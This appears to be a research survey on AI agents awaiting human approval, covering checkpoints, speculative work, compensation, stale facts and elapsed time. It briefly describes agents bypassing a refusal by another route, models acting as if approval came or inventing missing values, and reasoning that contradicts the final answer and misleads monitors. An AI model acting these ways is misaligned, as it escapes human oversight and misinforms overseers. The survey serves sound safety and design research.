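Somebody will notice if the new software fails to load the checkpoint. It is worse if the checkpoint loads without an error but the tool now behaves differently. Suppose Friday's migration tool made a backup automatically, and Saturday's update turned backups off by default. The saved arguments are still valid, and the approver sees the same request as on Friday, but the tool no longer makes a backup. Resuming with the old code avoids this, but also brings back any bug that Saturday's update fixed.

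The model may also change. The new model then continues from a plan that a different model wrote. The Claude Code edition of Anthropic's *Prompt caching* explains that each model has its own cache, so the new model must also process the whole context from scratch.

### A perfect copy of Friday

Even if the answer reaches the right run, nothing happens twice, and the software has not changed, the model receives on Monday exactly the text it had at 17:00 on Friday. That text includes the old table layout and the plan to run the script on Saturday night, with nothing to indicate that either is out of date.

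LangChain's documentation tells developers to reread external facts, such as prices and stock levels, after a long pause and before any action that depends on them, because restoring a checkpoint does not update them. Better checkpoints do not reduce the problem of stale data, and in one respect they make it worse. If the harness had lost its checkpoint over the weekend, the agent would have had to restart the task on Monday and would have read the tables as they were that morning.

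## How can an agent keep working while a request is pending?

A run that stops for approval can restart where it left off, but the agent does no work while it waits. To keep the agent working, the harness returns a result for the tool call immediately, and the person's decision reaches the model later in a new message.

### One call, two replies

Pan and Hou call the design of their work-order system the Agent-First Tool API, because it gives agents their own interface to the company's software. Each of its 85 tools has one of three modes. The 45 read tools change nothing, the 24 write tools change data within the caller's own area, and the 16 commit tools have effects that are irreversible or extend beyond that area. A tool can preview its changes before making them.

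The harness then works out the risk. Each tool starts at low, medium, high or critical risk, and the level rises by one for each aggravating factor, such as affecting more than 10 records or being irreversible. Any action that ends up high or critical needs approval. If Friday's migration started at medium, the thousands of customer records it touches would raise it to high, so a person would have to approve it.

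The harness first replies to the agent with an identifier for the pending approval and an estimated waiting time. The agent may have several requests open, so it needs the identifier to match each later answer to its request. The decision arrives through a callback, an automatic message that restarts the held action and adds the outcome to the agent's stream of events. A single tool call therefore gets two replies, and the second may arrive hundreds of messages after the first.

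Pan and Hou compared this interface with a conventional one on 50 tasks, using the same model, and the success rate rose from 64% to 88%. But they compared the interfaces as a whole and did not measure what agents did during the wait, so the result doesn't show that continuing to work while waiting helps.

The second reply must be unambiguous. *Nexus* (2026), which describes software for running agents across cloud servers and personal devices, specifies that neither an expired question nor a cancellation counts as approval. *Agentao* (2026) describes a harness that turns a refusal into a tool result that includes an instruction not to attempt the same thing by other means. Without that instruction, an agent that can't use the migration tool might try to run the script from the command line.

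*Nexus* also points out that running work asynchronously does not protect it from a crash. An agent that keeps working still needs checkpoints that cover both the pending request and the work done since.

### Can models handle late answers?

The model has to keep track of which requests are pending and hold off on any work that depends on them. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models two or three tasks at once and delaying the results of their tool calls. The best of 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed every task correctly in 38% of 712 cases. Its score fell with longer delays, from about 35% when results came up to one turn late to 26% when they came two turns late.

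Weaker models often continued with the same task as if the result had arrived, and sometimes made up the missing value. All 19 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform. The mistake is still worth testing for, because an agent that makes it while waiting for approval will act as if the person had said yes.

In these tests, the model still does one thing at a time. In *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents*, Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues (2026) instead run several strands of the same model at once. Each strand writes to its own block of memory and can read the others' blocks as they grow. For example, one strand can reason about a problem while another reports progress to the user. They used openly available Qwen models without extra training.

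Their simplest experiment also most closely resembles a late decision. A model starts on one of 500 maths problems with a detail missing, and the detail arrives while it is reasoning. In a second version, with 513 pairs of images, the model starts with an image that contains an error and gets the correct one later. The models could use the new information, but less well the later it came. With images, it sometimes came after the model had answered.

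In another experiment, the agents watched live system logs for faults such as memory leaks, on 34 tasks. The asynchronous agent got 55.88% right in 3,837 forward passes (single runs of the model, each of which can produce one token per strand). An ordinary agent that read everything before answering got 61.76% right in 8,452 passes. The difference in accuracy is two tasks, too few to mean much. The asynchronous agent saved time by using less than half as many passes, but it had about two strands active on average, so it probably generated nearly as much text.

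The results also depended on careful instructions. Before Yakushev and colleagues told the larger of the two models to ignore unrelated issues, it fell behind the live logs and got fewer than 10% of the tasks right. On football videos, the approach chose the right moments to comment more often than a model trained for video. In the game Doom, it reacted faster than an agent that reasoned before each move. Agents that wrote their own strands for Doom did well in one scenario and poorly in another.

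Yakushev and colleagues warn that a fast strand may take a harmful action before a slower strand that is reasoning or monitoring can intervene. An approval gate in the harness prevents this for the actions it covers, since no strand can bypass it. They also warn that new inputs can change an agent's behaviour while other computations are in progress. For example, one strand might read a refusal while another is still working on the assumption that the request will be approved.

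This kind of concurrency matters little for most approvals. If a person takes three hours to answer, it does little harm for the agent to finish its current step before reading the decision. Concurrency would help most when the person says no while the agent is in the middle of a long piece of work that the refusal makes useless.

### What the agent can work on

The agent can continue with work that doesn't depend on the decision, like the documentation in the Friday case. It can also do preparatory work that is easy to throw away, such as drafting the announcement to customers, writing a script that reverses the migration, or doing a dry run on a copy of the database. A dry run may help the approver decide, because it can reveal that the migration script breaks something.

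Speculative work, such as rewriting the company's application for the new tables, goes further and assumes the request will be approved. The idea comes from processor design, where a chip executes instructions before it is clear whether they are needed and discards the results if they aren't. *Speculative Actions* (2025) applies the idea to agents and includes people's responses among the things an agent can guess.

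The risk of speculative work depends mostly on where the agent does it. If the rewritten application is on a separate branch, a private line of changes to the code, the company can delete it in seconds. If the agent releases the application to customers, it will fail immediately because the old tables are still there.

*Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows* (Fareed, 2026) gives a test for which steps an agent may take on a guess. The step must have no side effects, be idempotent so that a corrected version overwrites it, or hold its effects back until the guess proves right. A queued email passes, but an email sent immediately or a credit card charge fails. The agent shouldn't take steps that fail the test, however much time they would save, because Fareed's formula for when to speculate accounts only for the computation wasted by a wrong guess.

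While a request is pending, an agent could take risky steps when it is confident of a yes, or it could use each tool's declared side effects to decide which calls are safe to run early. *SPECMEM* (2026) compares the two policies in a simulation with streams of 400 tool calls. Relying on confidence reduced the harm from wrong guesses but did not eliminate it. Relying on declared side effects eliminated it by construction and still let about 214 safe calls per stream run early, though it delayed about 41 calls that would have been correct. That delay seems acceptable, provided the declarations are accurate.

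### Keeping track of what depends on the answer

When the decision comes, the harness must identify which work relied on it. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang et al., 2026) solves a similar problem for voice assistants that start working before the user has finished speaking. Its harness stores tool calls as a graph in which each call points to the earlier calls whose results it needs. Read-only calls run immediately, while calls that change something wait until the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan.

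If the model cancels a call, the harness also cancels every call that depended on it. It then adds a cancellation notice to the context so that the model does not keep waiting for a result. With OpenAI's real-time model, this made the assistant 1.3 times as fast on one benchmark and 1.7 times as fast on another, while accuracy fell from 71.6% to 71.0% on the first and from 54.9% to 53.2% on the second.

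A pending approval could be another item in such a graph. The migration would be a held call, and the rewritten application would depend on it, but the unrelated documentation would not. If the approver rejected the migration, the harness could find all the work that depends on it without querying the model.

The graph doesn't detect changes from outside. *TomasuLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses such changes for coding agents that wait for slow tools. Its system predicts the agent's next action, runs it early in a private copy of the workspace and records the version of every file the action read. Before using the result, it compares those versions with the current ones. If a file has changed, it discards the copy and runs the action again. It never accepted a result it should have rejected in 4,010 such checks, and agents worked about 1.3 times as fast. Some actions, such as restarting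 a service, can't run early because their effects reach beyond the private copy of the files.

Both systems were designed for waits of seconds or minutes, and both track only what passes through the tools. An agent that has spent two hours on the new tables may describe them in the supposedly independent documentation because they are still in its context. No tool result links the documentation to the tables, so the harness would keep it even if the request were refused. A simple precaution is to have the agent do all speculative work on a branch labelled with the approval's identifier, and to give the independent work to a separate agent that has never read the plan.

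### What a refusal requires

Deleting a draft or private branch is enough to undo the work in it. If the agent has changed something shared, the harness may be able to restore the earlier state, but this also erases any changes colleagues have made there since. Restoring an earlier state can't undo some steps, such as placing an order with another company.

These steps need a compensating action, a new action that offsets the old one, such as cancelling the order. The classic method is the saga, which *POLAR* (2026) traces to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987. A saga splits a long job into steps and pairs each step with a compensating action. If the job fails partway, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, normally in reverse order.

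Suppose the agent rents a temporary server, installs the new version of the application on it and moves three colleagues' test accounts there. After a refusal, it should move the accounts back, delete the application and then release the server. If it released the server first, the accounts would point to a machine that the company no longer has.

Agents make sagas harder because they choose their steps as they go, so developers can't write the whole recovery in advance. In *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) have the harness log every tool call and work backwards through the log when something fails. Developers can declare which action undoes another, such as "cancel flight" for "book flight", or let a model find these pairs.

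In the hardest test of the logging system, an agent books flights for three people, the third booking fails, and the first two have to be cancelled. An ordinary agent failed in all three attempts, even with instructions on how to recover. The logging system succeeded in two of three attempts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Three attempts are too few to rank the models, but they show that a log and a list of tools do not guarantee a clean recovery. The system also treats a tool as having no side effects if it can't find a compensating action for it. This is wrong for email, which has no compensating action because a sent message can't be unsent.

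Two papers disagree about whether an agent needs separate approval to compensate for an action. *Agent libOS* (2026) requires separate authorization for any compensating action. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), permission for an action includes permission to compensate for it if the conditions for the action no longer hold. The stricter rule could leave the temporary server running for another weekend while the agent waits for permission to release it. The looser rule seems fine for releasing a server, but not for deleting data that a colleague may have started to use.

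Many systems don't support any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed.

### An example in hours

Suppose an agent requests approval 2 hours into a job and gets an answer 3 hours later. It has 1 hour of work left that doesn't depend on the answer and 5 hours that do. If the approver refuses, the agent has to do other work in place of those 5 hours, which also takes 5 hours.

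If the agent stops until the answer arrives at hour 5, it still has 6 hours of work left and finishes at hour 11. If it does only the independent work while waiting, it completes that at hour 3, waits until hour 5 and finishes at hour 10. If it also speculates that the answer will be yes, it spends hours 3 to 5 on the dependent work. If the answer is yes, 3 hours of work remain and it finishes at hour 8. If the answer is no, it loses 2 hours of work, starts the replacement at hour 5 and finishes at hour 10.

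| What the agent does during the wait | Finish if approved | Finish if refused | Average with a 20% chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Hour 11 | Hour 11 | Hour 11 |
| Independent work only | Hour 10 | Hour 10 | Hour 10 |
| Independent, then speculative work | Hour 8 | Hour 10 | Hour 8.4 |

The last figure is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 10. Speculation looks good here at any refusal rate, because the agent would otherwise have been idle for those 2 hours. If the refusal rate were 39%, as it is for plans in Claude Code, the average would still be about hour 8.8.

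The agent can get part of this benefit without speculating if it asks sooner. Suppose it had spent one of its first 2 hours on independent work that could have waited. If it had asked at hour 1 and done that work during the wait, the answer would have come at hour 4 and the job would have finished at hour 9.

In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) prove a related result for questions whose answers the agent could also search for. An agent with nothing else to do may do best to search first and ask only if the search fails. An agent with other work left may do better to ask immediately, because the person can answer while it works. In one of their examples, asking immediately raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%, so the agent saves time but takes more of the person's attention. An agent can't look up an approval in old records, so it has even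 less reason to delay asking, as long as the request is complete.

### What the sum omits

The table assumes that the agent can do the dependent work before the migration runs. The agent can rewrite the application against a test copy of the new tables, but it can't check how the application performs with live customers. If the agent can do only 1 of the 5 hours of dependent work early, speculation finishes at hour 9.

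It also assumes that cleaning up takes no time. With a 20% chance of refusal, speculation is slower on average than independent work alone only if cleaning up takes more than 8 hours. Deleting a branch takes seconds, so the assumption is harmless for work like that. But cleanup time doesn't measure the harm of emailing 10,000 customers about a migration that will not happen.

After a refusal, the context still contains 2 hours of reasoning, code and test results that assume the new tables exist. Hooper and colleagues' harness discards the result of a cancelled call if the model has not processed it yet, but it can't undo the effect of a result the model has already processed. The agent may use a column name from the abandoned design in the replacement. The harness could go back to a checkpoint from hour 3, before the speculative work began, and add only the refusal and the approver's reason.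 This removes the false assumptions, but also anything useful the agent learned in those 2 hours.

Finally, the 20% chance of refusal may fall once the approver can see the finished work. Refusing at hour 2 means turning down a proposal, but refusing at hour 5 means throwing away a rewritten application that already passes its tests, which some people will find harder. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) makes a similar argument, that making some steps very easy to undo changes how people and agents treat the steps that nobody can undo. An approver might approve the irreversible migration too readily because everything around it is so easy to reverse.

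While a request is pending, the harness should tell the approver about any problems the agent finds, but not how much of the speculative work is already done. If the rewritten application fails a billing test at hour 4, for example, the approver needs to know, because the failure may be the best available evidence that the migration would do damage. The approver would miss it if the harness showed only the request as it stood at hour 2.

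## What goes out of date while an agent waits?

The text of a saved context stays the same from Friday to Monday, but it may become less accurate as the world changes. If the agent kept working during the wait, its context also mixes old and new information, such as a table layout it read on Friday and a file it read an hour ago.

### Which changes matter

*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, defines a stale action as one that was valid for the screen the agent saw but is no longer valid when the agent carries it out. The definition excludes the agent's own mistakes. If the migration script would have damaged even Friday's tables, it was wrong from the start, and a faster answer would not have helped.

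The world can also change without making the action wrong. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is about to put a data snapshot into use because the snapshot has passed validation. If a later validation fails, the action is no longer safe, but an update to an audit field in the snapshot's record only gives the record a new version number and leaves the action as safe as before. Similarly, a customer who signs up on Saturday changes the database but not the layout of its tables, so the migration script is unaffected. The action's safety depends on whether its preconditions have changed, and those may be a small part of everything the agent has read.

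### What can lapse over a weekend

Observations, such as Friday's reading of the table layout, are the simplest case. An observation starts to age as soon as the agent makes it, which may be long before the agent asks for approval. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tests this with an agent that has to click on a moving balloon. The click arrives at the same moment in each version of the test, and only the image used to choose its coordinates differs. At higher speeds, clicks based on the initial image always missed, while clicks based on the latest image before the agent committed to its action always hit. If the agent in the Friday case had read the tables at 13:00, that reading would already have been four hours old at 17:00, however quickly the approver answered.

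The plan can go out of date even if everything the agent read is still true, because the plan also depends on things the agent had no reason to read. Suppose the plan locks the customer table for 20 minutes, which is harmless because nothing else uses the table at night. On Sunday the sales team starts a nightly export from the table. The export doesn't change the table's layout, so rereading the layout would not reveal the conflict. Rereading also doesn't update the plan by itself. If the agent finds a new column on Monday, its script is still written for the old layout.

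Credentials and permissions can lapse separately. A credential is what the database checks, such as the access token, while a permission is the company's decision that the agent may do something. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes tokens, signed links and login sessions that a service issues with a fixed lifetime and rejects afterwards. Like Friday's token, these cause an error once they expire, but a withdrawn permission may not. If the employee who started the run moves to another team on Saturday and nobody cancels the agent's token, the token still opens the database. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, traces such lingering permissions to a common design fault: "authorization is checked once and trusted forever".

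The user's wishes can change too. The manager who asked for the migration might learn on Sunday that a large customer is about to audit its records, and want to postpone it. The harness can reread a table, but it can't check what the manager wants unless it asks or the manager has written it down. The approver may be a different person who doesn't know that the manager wants to postpone.

Words such as "tonight" and "tomorrow" go out of date because their meaning depends on when someone says them. An instruction given on Friday to "run it tomorrow night" means Saturday night, but a model that reads it on Monday without a date could take it to mean Tuesday night. "The latest backup" and "the engineer on call" have the same problem. Writing out the date and time prevents the misreading, but an agent that resumes on Monday will still have missed Saturday's maintenance window.

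Finally, the approver's reasons for saying yes may no longer hold. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026), someone approves paying an invoice, and the vendor is then blocked. The payment still matches the approval, but the company no longer wants to pay that vendor.

This can happen even if the approver answers immediately. Suppose the approver was still at their desk at 17:00 on Friday and approved the migration because a database specialist would be on duty on Saturday night. If the specialist fell ill on Saturday, the reason for the approval would no longer hold when the migration window opened. The harness couldn't detect this, because the approver clicked a button and didn't record the reason.

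### A simple model of how fast facts lapse

In *Probabilistic Causal Reasoning*, work from the 1980s, Dean and Kanazawa (2013) wanted a robot foreman to plan the loading of trucks at a factory. Most planning systems at the time assumed that a fact stayed true until they could predict an event that would end it. Dean and Kanazawa point out that systems often can't predict such an event. For example, a commuter who leaves a newspaper on a train can be fairly sure it will be gone by the next trip, without knowing who will take it or when.

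They therefore gave each fact a probability of still being true and lowered it over time. For example, the probability that a truck is still at the dock might fall by 5% every 15 minutes, leaving 81% after an hour.

The same idea gives a rough model of an action that waits for approval. If a fact changes at an average rate of r per hour, the chance that it has not changed after t hours is exp(−rt). If the action depends on n such facts and they change independently, the chances multiply:

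chance that all n facts still hold = exp(−nrt)

The table assumes, purely for illustration, that each fact changes once per 100 hours on average, so r is 0.01.

| Facts that must all hold | After 1 hour | After 16 hours (overnight) | After 64 hours (the weekend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 85% | 53% |
| 5 | 95% | 45% | 4% |
| 20 | 82% | 4% | Under 0.001% |

A single fact is more likely than not to still be true after the weekend, but at least one of five facts will almost certainly have changed. The risk depends on the number of facts (n) multiplied by the waiting time (t), so an action with 20 preconditions is as likely to be out of date after one night as an action with 5 is after the whole weekend. An agent can therefore reduce the risk by requesting approval for an action that depends on fewer facts, or by getting a faster answer.

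### Where the model goes wrong

The model assumes that changes are equally likely at every hour. Brewington and Cybenko (2000), in *How dynamic is the web?*, checked this kind of assumption by monitoring more than two million web pages for over seven months. The time between changes to a typical page roughly followed the exponential pattern. But changes peaked during US working hours and became rarer at weekends, so a constant rate describes any particular day poorly.

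This can reverse the conclusion about weekends. Suppose the five facts change as often as before on average, but only between 09:00 and 17:00 on weekdays. Each then changes about once per 24 working hours. All five would still hold after the 64 hours from Friday at 17:00 to Monday at 09:00, because none of those are working hours. A wait of the same length from Monday at 17:00 to Thursday at 09:00 includes 16 working hours, which reduces the chance that all five hold to 3%. After one hour on a Tuesday morning, the chance would be 81%, so that wait would be riskier than the whole weekend. Real weekends are less safe than this because companies often schedule maintenance for them, as in the Friday case.

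Some facts stop being true at a fixed time rather than at random. A token with a one-hour lifetime works after 59 minutes and fails after 61. With a rate of one change per hour, the model would give about a 37% chance that the token works at 59 minutes and 36% at 61. Fixed end times are easier to plan for than random changes, since the harness could have calculated on Friday that an answer on Monday would miss the maintenance window.

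The model is too pessimistic in two respects. First, it treats each fact as changing independently, but a colleague's software release might alter the tables, the migration tool and the permissions all at once. If the five facts only ever changed together, the chance that they all stay true for 64 hours would be 53% instead of 4%. Second, it doesn't include the chance that a fact becomes true again, as when a maintenance window reopens the following Saturday.

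Facts also change at very different rates. Among the pages that Brewington and Cybenko observed at least six times, up to 4% had changed at every visit, while 56% never changed during the observation period. If the rates are known, the model can account for this by replacing nr with the sum of the individual rates. If one fact changes every 25 hours and four others every 400 hours, the sum is still 0.05, but the fast one accounts for 80% of it. Rereading that fact before acting would remove most of the risk.

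A bigger problem is that age sometimes matters very little. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated self-adjusting systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. They used a fixed rule to accept or reject each proposed action, then applied the rule to the same action again using the system's state some steps later. After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3% to 48.4% of actions, depending on the system. Among actions the rule had accepted, 3.4% to 24.7% were no longer acceptable.

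In a simulated marketplace, the share of changed verdicts rose from 16.5% after one step to 32.7% after eight, broadly as the model would predict. But in two other systems, the share was already near 48% after one step and hardly changed after that. Those systems may stay close to the limit set by the rule, so that the verdict flips back and forth. A team that has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits is in a similar position, because one small payment can invalidate a pending request. A team that has spent 2 could safely wait much longer. The percentages don't apply to human approval, because a simulator step has no fixed length in hours and the approver was a rule.

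### The gap between checking and using

Computer security researchers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A program checks that something is true, then acts as if it still were after it has changed. Bishop and Dilger describe these flaws in their 1996 paper, *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, and trace the idea to earlier research on operating systems.

In their main example, a program with full rights over a Unix computer saves data to a file on behalf of an ordinary user. It checks that the user is allowed to write to a file called /tmp/X, then opens it. Between these two steps, an attacker deletes the file and gives its name to the system's password file. The program then opens the password file for writing, although the user has no right to change it. The name stayed the same but came to refer to a different file, much as "tomorrow night" came to refer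 to a different night.

Bishop and Dilger give two conditions for an attack: time must pass between the check and the use, and someone untrusted must be able to change what was checked during that time. A pending approval meets the first condition by design, because the person's decision is the check and the agent's action is the use. Even without an attacker, the approval can go wrong if a well-meaning colleague edits a table in the meantime.

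Shortening the interval only partly helps. According to MITRE's *CWE-367*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, a shorter interval may make an attack harder but "will not fix the problem". Zheng and colleagues demonstrated this with 16 operations on a real database, including a change to a table's layout. In one setup, the software reread and checked the record before writing to it. When the researchers forced a change between the check and the write, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check.

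The 45.5% figure matches the share of tested conditions that contained a harmful change (five of 11), so it appears that every harmful change got through. The figure doesn't measure how often this would happen in practice. Outside an experiment, a colleague's edit would rarely land in such a brief moment. A fresh check just before the migration runs would therefore remove nearly all the risk from a 64-hour wait, at least for the facts the check covers.

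### How often agents leave a gap

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) published the first study of this flaw in agents built on language models. They started with 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks and kept the 66 that needed at least two tool calls and were not about malicious instructions. They then checked the correct sequence of calls for each task by hand and found that 56 of the 66 (85%) had a call that reads something and a later call that assumes it has not changed. The share among all tasks would be lower, because a task with a single call can't have the gap. The 56 are tasks in which a badly timed change could cause a failure, whether or not one did.

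They tried three defences, using GPT-4o as the model:

- Rewriting the user's instructions to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of calls detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the reference solutions, and only 14% in the agent's own plans.
- Fusing two calls into one, so that the model doesn't have to think in between, cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

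With all three defences in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a drop of about three runs, too few to be confident that the defences had an effect. The starting figure of 12% is also oddly low, given that 55 of the 66 plans were vulnerable. The researchers may have counted vulnerable runs with the monitor, since 14% of 55 plans is about 8, or 12% of 66. If so, most vulnerable runs are missing from both percentages.

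Fusing succeeds most clearly at shortening the gap, but it can't remove a gap in which a person is deciding. If a fused tool reads the table layout and immediately runs the migration, the person has no chance to say no. If the tool pauses for approval, the gap returns, and a 64-hour wait is about 135,000 times as long as 1.7 seconds. The harness could instead wait for approval before calling a tool that rereads the layout and runs the migration. The software would then act on a fresh reading, but the person would still have decided based on the old layout.

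### Agents that use a web browser

Web pages change often enough that the gap matters even when nobody has to approve anything. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested 10 open-source browser agents on nine pages they had built and five real websites. Each case involved one of three kinds of change between the agent's look at the page and its action:

- The layout changes. For example, a subscription pop-up covers the button that the agent is about to click.
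- The data changes. For example, the user has told the agent to buy a ticket if it costs at most $600, and the price rises from $500 to $700.
- Something expires, such as a one-time password.

All 10 agents failed every case in which data changed or something expired. Three handled the layout changes because they select a button by its identity in the page's code, but that doesn't help if the price next to the button has changed. The other seven failed every layout change too, mostly because they click at a position on the screen, where there may now be a different button. The test pages were scheduled to change before the agents acted, so these results show how agents respond to such changes but don't measure how often they happen in practice.

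Jiang and colleagues then tried to protect one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. They added a warning to its instructions that pages could change, but this made no measurable difference because the agent still chose its action from the old page and carried it out on the new one. A more capable model would have the same problem if it took as long to decide.

Software that recorded changes to the page while the model was processing, and cancelled the action if it found any, cut the failure rate from 100% to zero across all 14 cases, each run 10 times. It shortened the unprotected gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds to each step.

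This check is strict enough to cancel an action over a harmless change, such as a new advertisement. When the wait is only 10 seconds, this matters little, because the agent can look at the page again and choose a new action. Over a weekend, a busy page would almost certainly change, so the check would cancel nearly every approved action, including those that were still right, and a person would have to approve each one again.

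## Do models notice that time has passed?

Software that cancels an action whenever anything has changed is too strict for a wait of several days. Ideally, the model would realise on Monday that 64 hours had passed and reread the tables before running Friday's script. To do that, it has to find out the time, work out that Friday's plan may no longer hold, and change the plan. In recent experiments, most models could read a clock correctly, but many then followed a plan they had just described as out of date in their reasoning.

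### What a model can know about the time

A model doesn't experience the wait between two calls. According to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026), a model learns from training how long tasks usually take people, and the harness can put timestamps in its context. But the model can't measure how fast it writes or how long it has been writing, and it has no basis for estimating how long a user will take to reply.

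If the harness resumes a run without adding the current time, the model can notice the wait only by chance, for example because a tool result contains a date. An agent that can run shell commands could check the time, but the word "approved" gives it no reason to do so.

### Deciding whether to look again

A model that knows the time still has to judge whether old information is good enough to use. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested this judgement with the TicToc dataset. Its 76 scenarios range from patent records, which rarely change, to stock prices and intensive-care monitors, which change within seconds. In each dialogue, the agent uses a tool to look something up or change something, and the user later asks a question that the earlier result could answer. For example, a user has the agent book a flight, talks about other things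 and then asks whether the booking went through. The agent can answer from its context or call the tool again.

The dataset has 1,864 dialogues, each in three versions that differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The waits average 3 seconds, 3 minutes and 3 hours in the fastest-changing scenarios, and 3 minutes, 3 days and 3 months in the slowest. At least five people judged whether the agent should answer directly or look again in each of the 5,592 versions. Cheng and colleagues kept the 3,016 versions with a clear verdict, so the test leaves out the 46% that people found debatable.

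The main score averages how often the model looked again when people wanted it to and how often it answered directly when people wanted that. A model that always looks again gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so it scores 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just over 55%, as expected when nothing in the text distinguishes a wait of 3 minutes from one of 3 days. With a timestamp on every message, the best model still scored no more than 65%. Timestamps made most models look again more often, whether or not people thought it necessary, but didn't make them much better at telling a fresh reading from an old one.

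Models also looked again more often in longer dialogues, even among dialogues with similar waits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old their information is. If so, synchronous and asynchronous approval would cause opposite errors. A synchronous pause adds no turns, so on Monday morning the model would treat Friday's reading of the tables as if it had just happened. An agent that worked all weekend under asynchronous approval would have a much longer context, and it may reread a file that it opened a minute ago.

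Letting the models reason first made little difference. Fewer than 4% of the reasoning texts from the Qwen3 models contained a timestamp. Earlier research found that models handle dates quite well when asked about them, but none of the questions here were about dates.

Cheng and colleagues added a reminder that the environment may be dynamic and that the model should be aware of elapsed time, but it had little or no effect. A longer prompt with example rules helped OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini considerably, but did little for most of the other models. Training worked best. The researchers trained five small open models on 50 of the scenarios, using pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and all five improved greatly on the other 26. The low scores therefore probably reflect what the models had been trained to do, and developers may well have fixed some of the problem since.

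The TicToc scores are now mostly of historical interest, because they date from October 2025 and nobody appears to have published results for newer models on the same test. The score also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which doesn't suit an approval. Checking the tables unnecessarily takes a second, while skipping a necessary check could mean running Friday's script on a table it was not written for. A model that always checked again would score 50% on TicToc but would be a good choice for the migration.

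### Knowing the date and following the old plan

A test from November 2026 resembles a resumed run more closely. In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a user discuss an appointment with an assistant on 1 March and then return to the same conversation later. The records stay the same and only the date changes. In one case, the user has a health check on 6 May at 09:00. The records contain the booking, notes on how to prepare, an unrelated invitation, and the user's earlier plan to rest tonight and try again tomorrow. The user then asks how to spend the evening.

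On 5 May, the assistant should help the user get ready. By 5 June, the appointment is a month old and nothing in the records shows whether the user went, so the assistant should drop the preparations without assuming that the user did. Su and colleagues collected 940 responses from five models, covering up to 19 kinds of appointment. An automated judge decided whether each response treated the appointment as still to come. A second judge, from a different model family, agreed in 366 of 379 cases.

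In the basic version, the question doesn't give the date, but the model can call a clock tool. The four models (of five) that write out their reasoning called the clock in 157 of 168 responses, evidently because "tonight" depends on the date. But after the event had passed, 42 of the 92 responses that followed a clock call made no use of the result and still treated the event as upcoming.

A longer absence didn't help models notice that time had passed. Su and colleagues compared the same cases one day before the event and 30 days after it. At 30 days, 17 of 40 responses still treated the event as upcoming, and at 120 days, 18 of 39 did.

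In nearly all the failures where the reasoning was visible, the model had noticed that the date was past. The researchers searched the reasoning behind 346 responses, including some where the harness had supplied the date, and found a statement that the event was over in 342 of them. In 116 of those 342, the answer still treated the event as upcoming. In the health-check case, DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the clock and reasoned that 6 May was a month ago. It then advised the user to write down the details of the 6 May appointment, go to bed early and try again tomorrow. The newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also noticed that the date had passed, but asked the user which upcoming event to plan for.

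The advice to try again tomorrow comes almost word for word from the old plan. One explanation Su and colleagues offer is that the model reads "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the saved notes as if someone had just written them. Their experiment doesn't test this, but it would be the same mistake as reading Friday's "run it tomorrow night" on Monday and taking it to mean Tuesday. Another explanation they offer is that models favor concrete answers, and the old checklist is the most concrete thing in the records.

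The mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its answer also matters to anyone who monitors the agent by reading its reasoning. A monitor might find a sentence such as "the maintenance window has passed" and wrongly conclude that the agent had changed its plan.

### Supplying the date or supplying the conclusion

Su and colleagues then gave the models more help. In one version, the user's question included the current date. In another, the harness called the clock and inserted the result before the model began. In the last, the harness added a note with the current date, the event date and a statement that the event date had passed. The table shows how many responses still treated a past event as upcoming, excluding those the judge couldn't classify.

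| Model | Clock tool available | Date in the question | Clock result inserted | Note that the date has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

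The models fail for different reasons. After the event date, qwen3-vl-plus never called the clock, so it was wrong nearly every time, but it made almost no mistakes once it had the date. A timestamp from the harness would be enough for a model like that. DeepSeek-V4-Flash nearly always called the clock and was still wrong in 84% of responses. Inserting the clock result hardly helped, and only the explicit note solved the problem.

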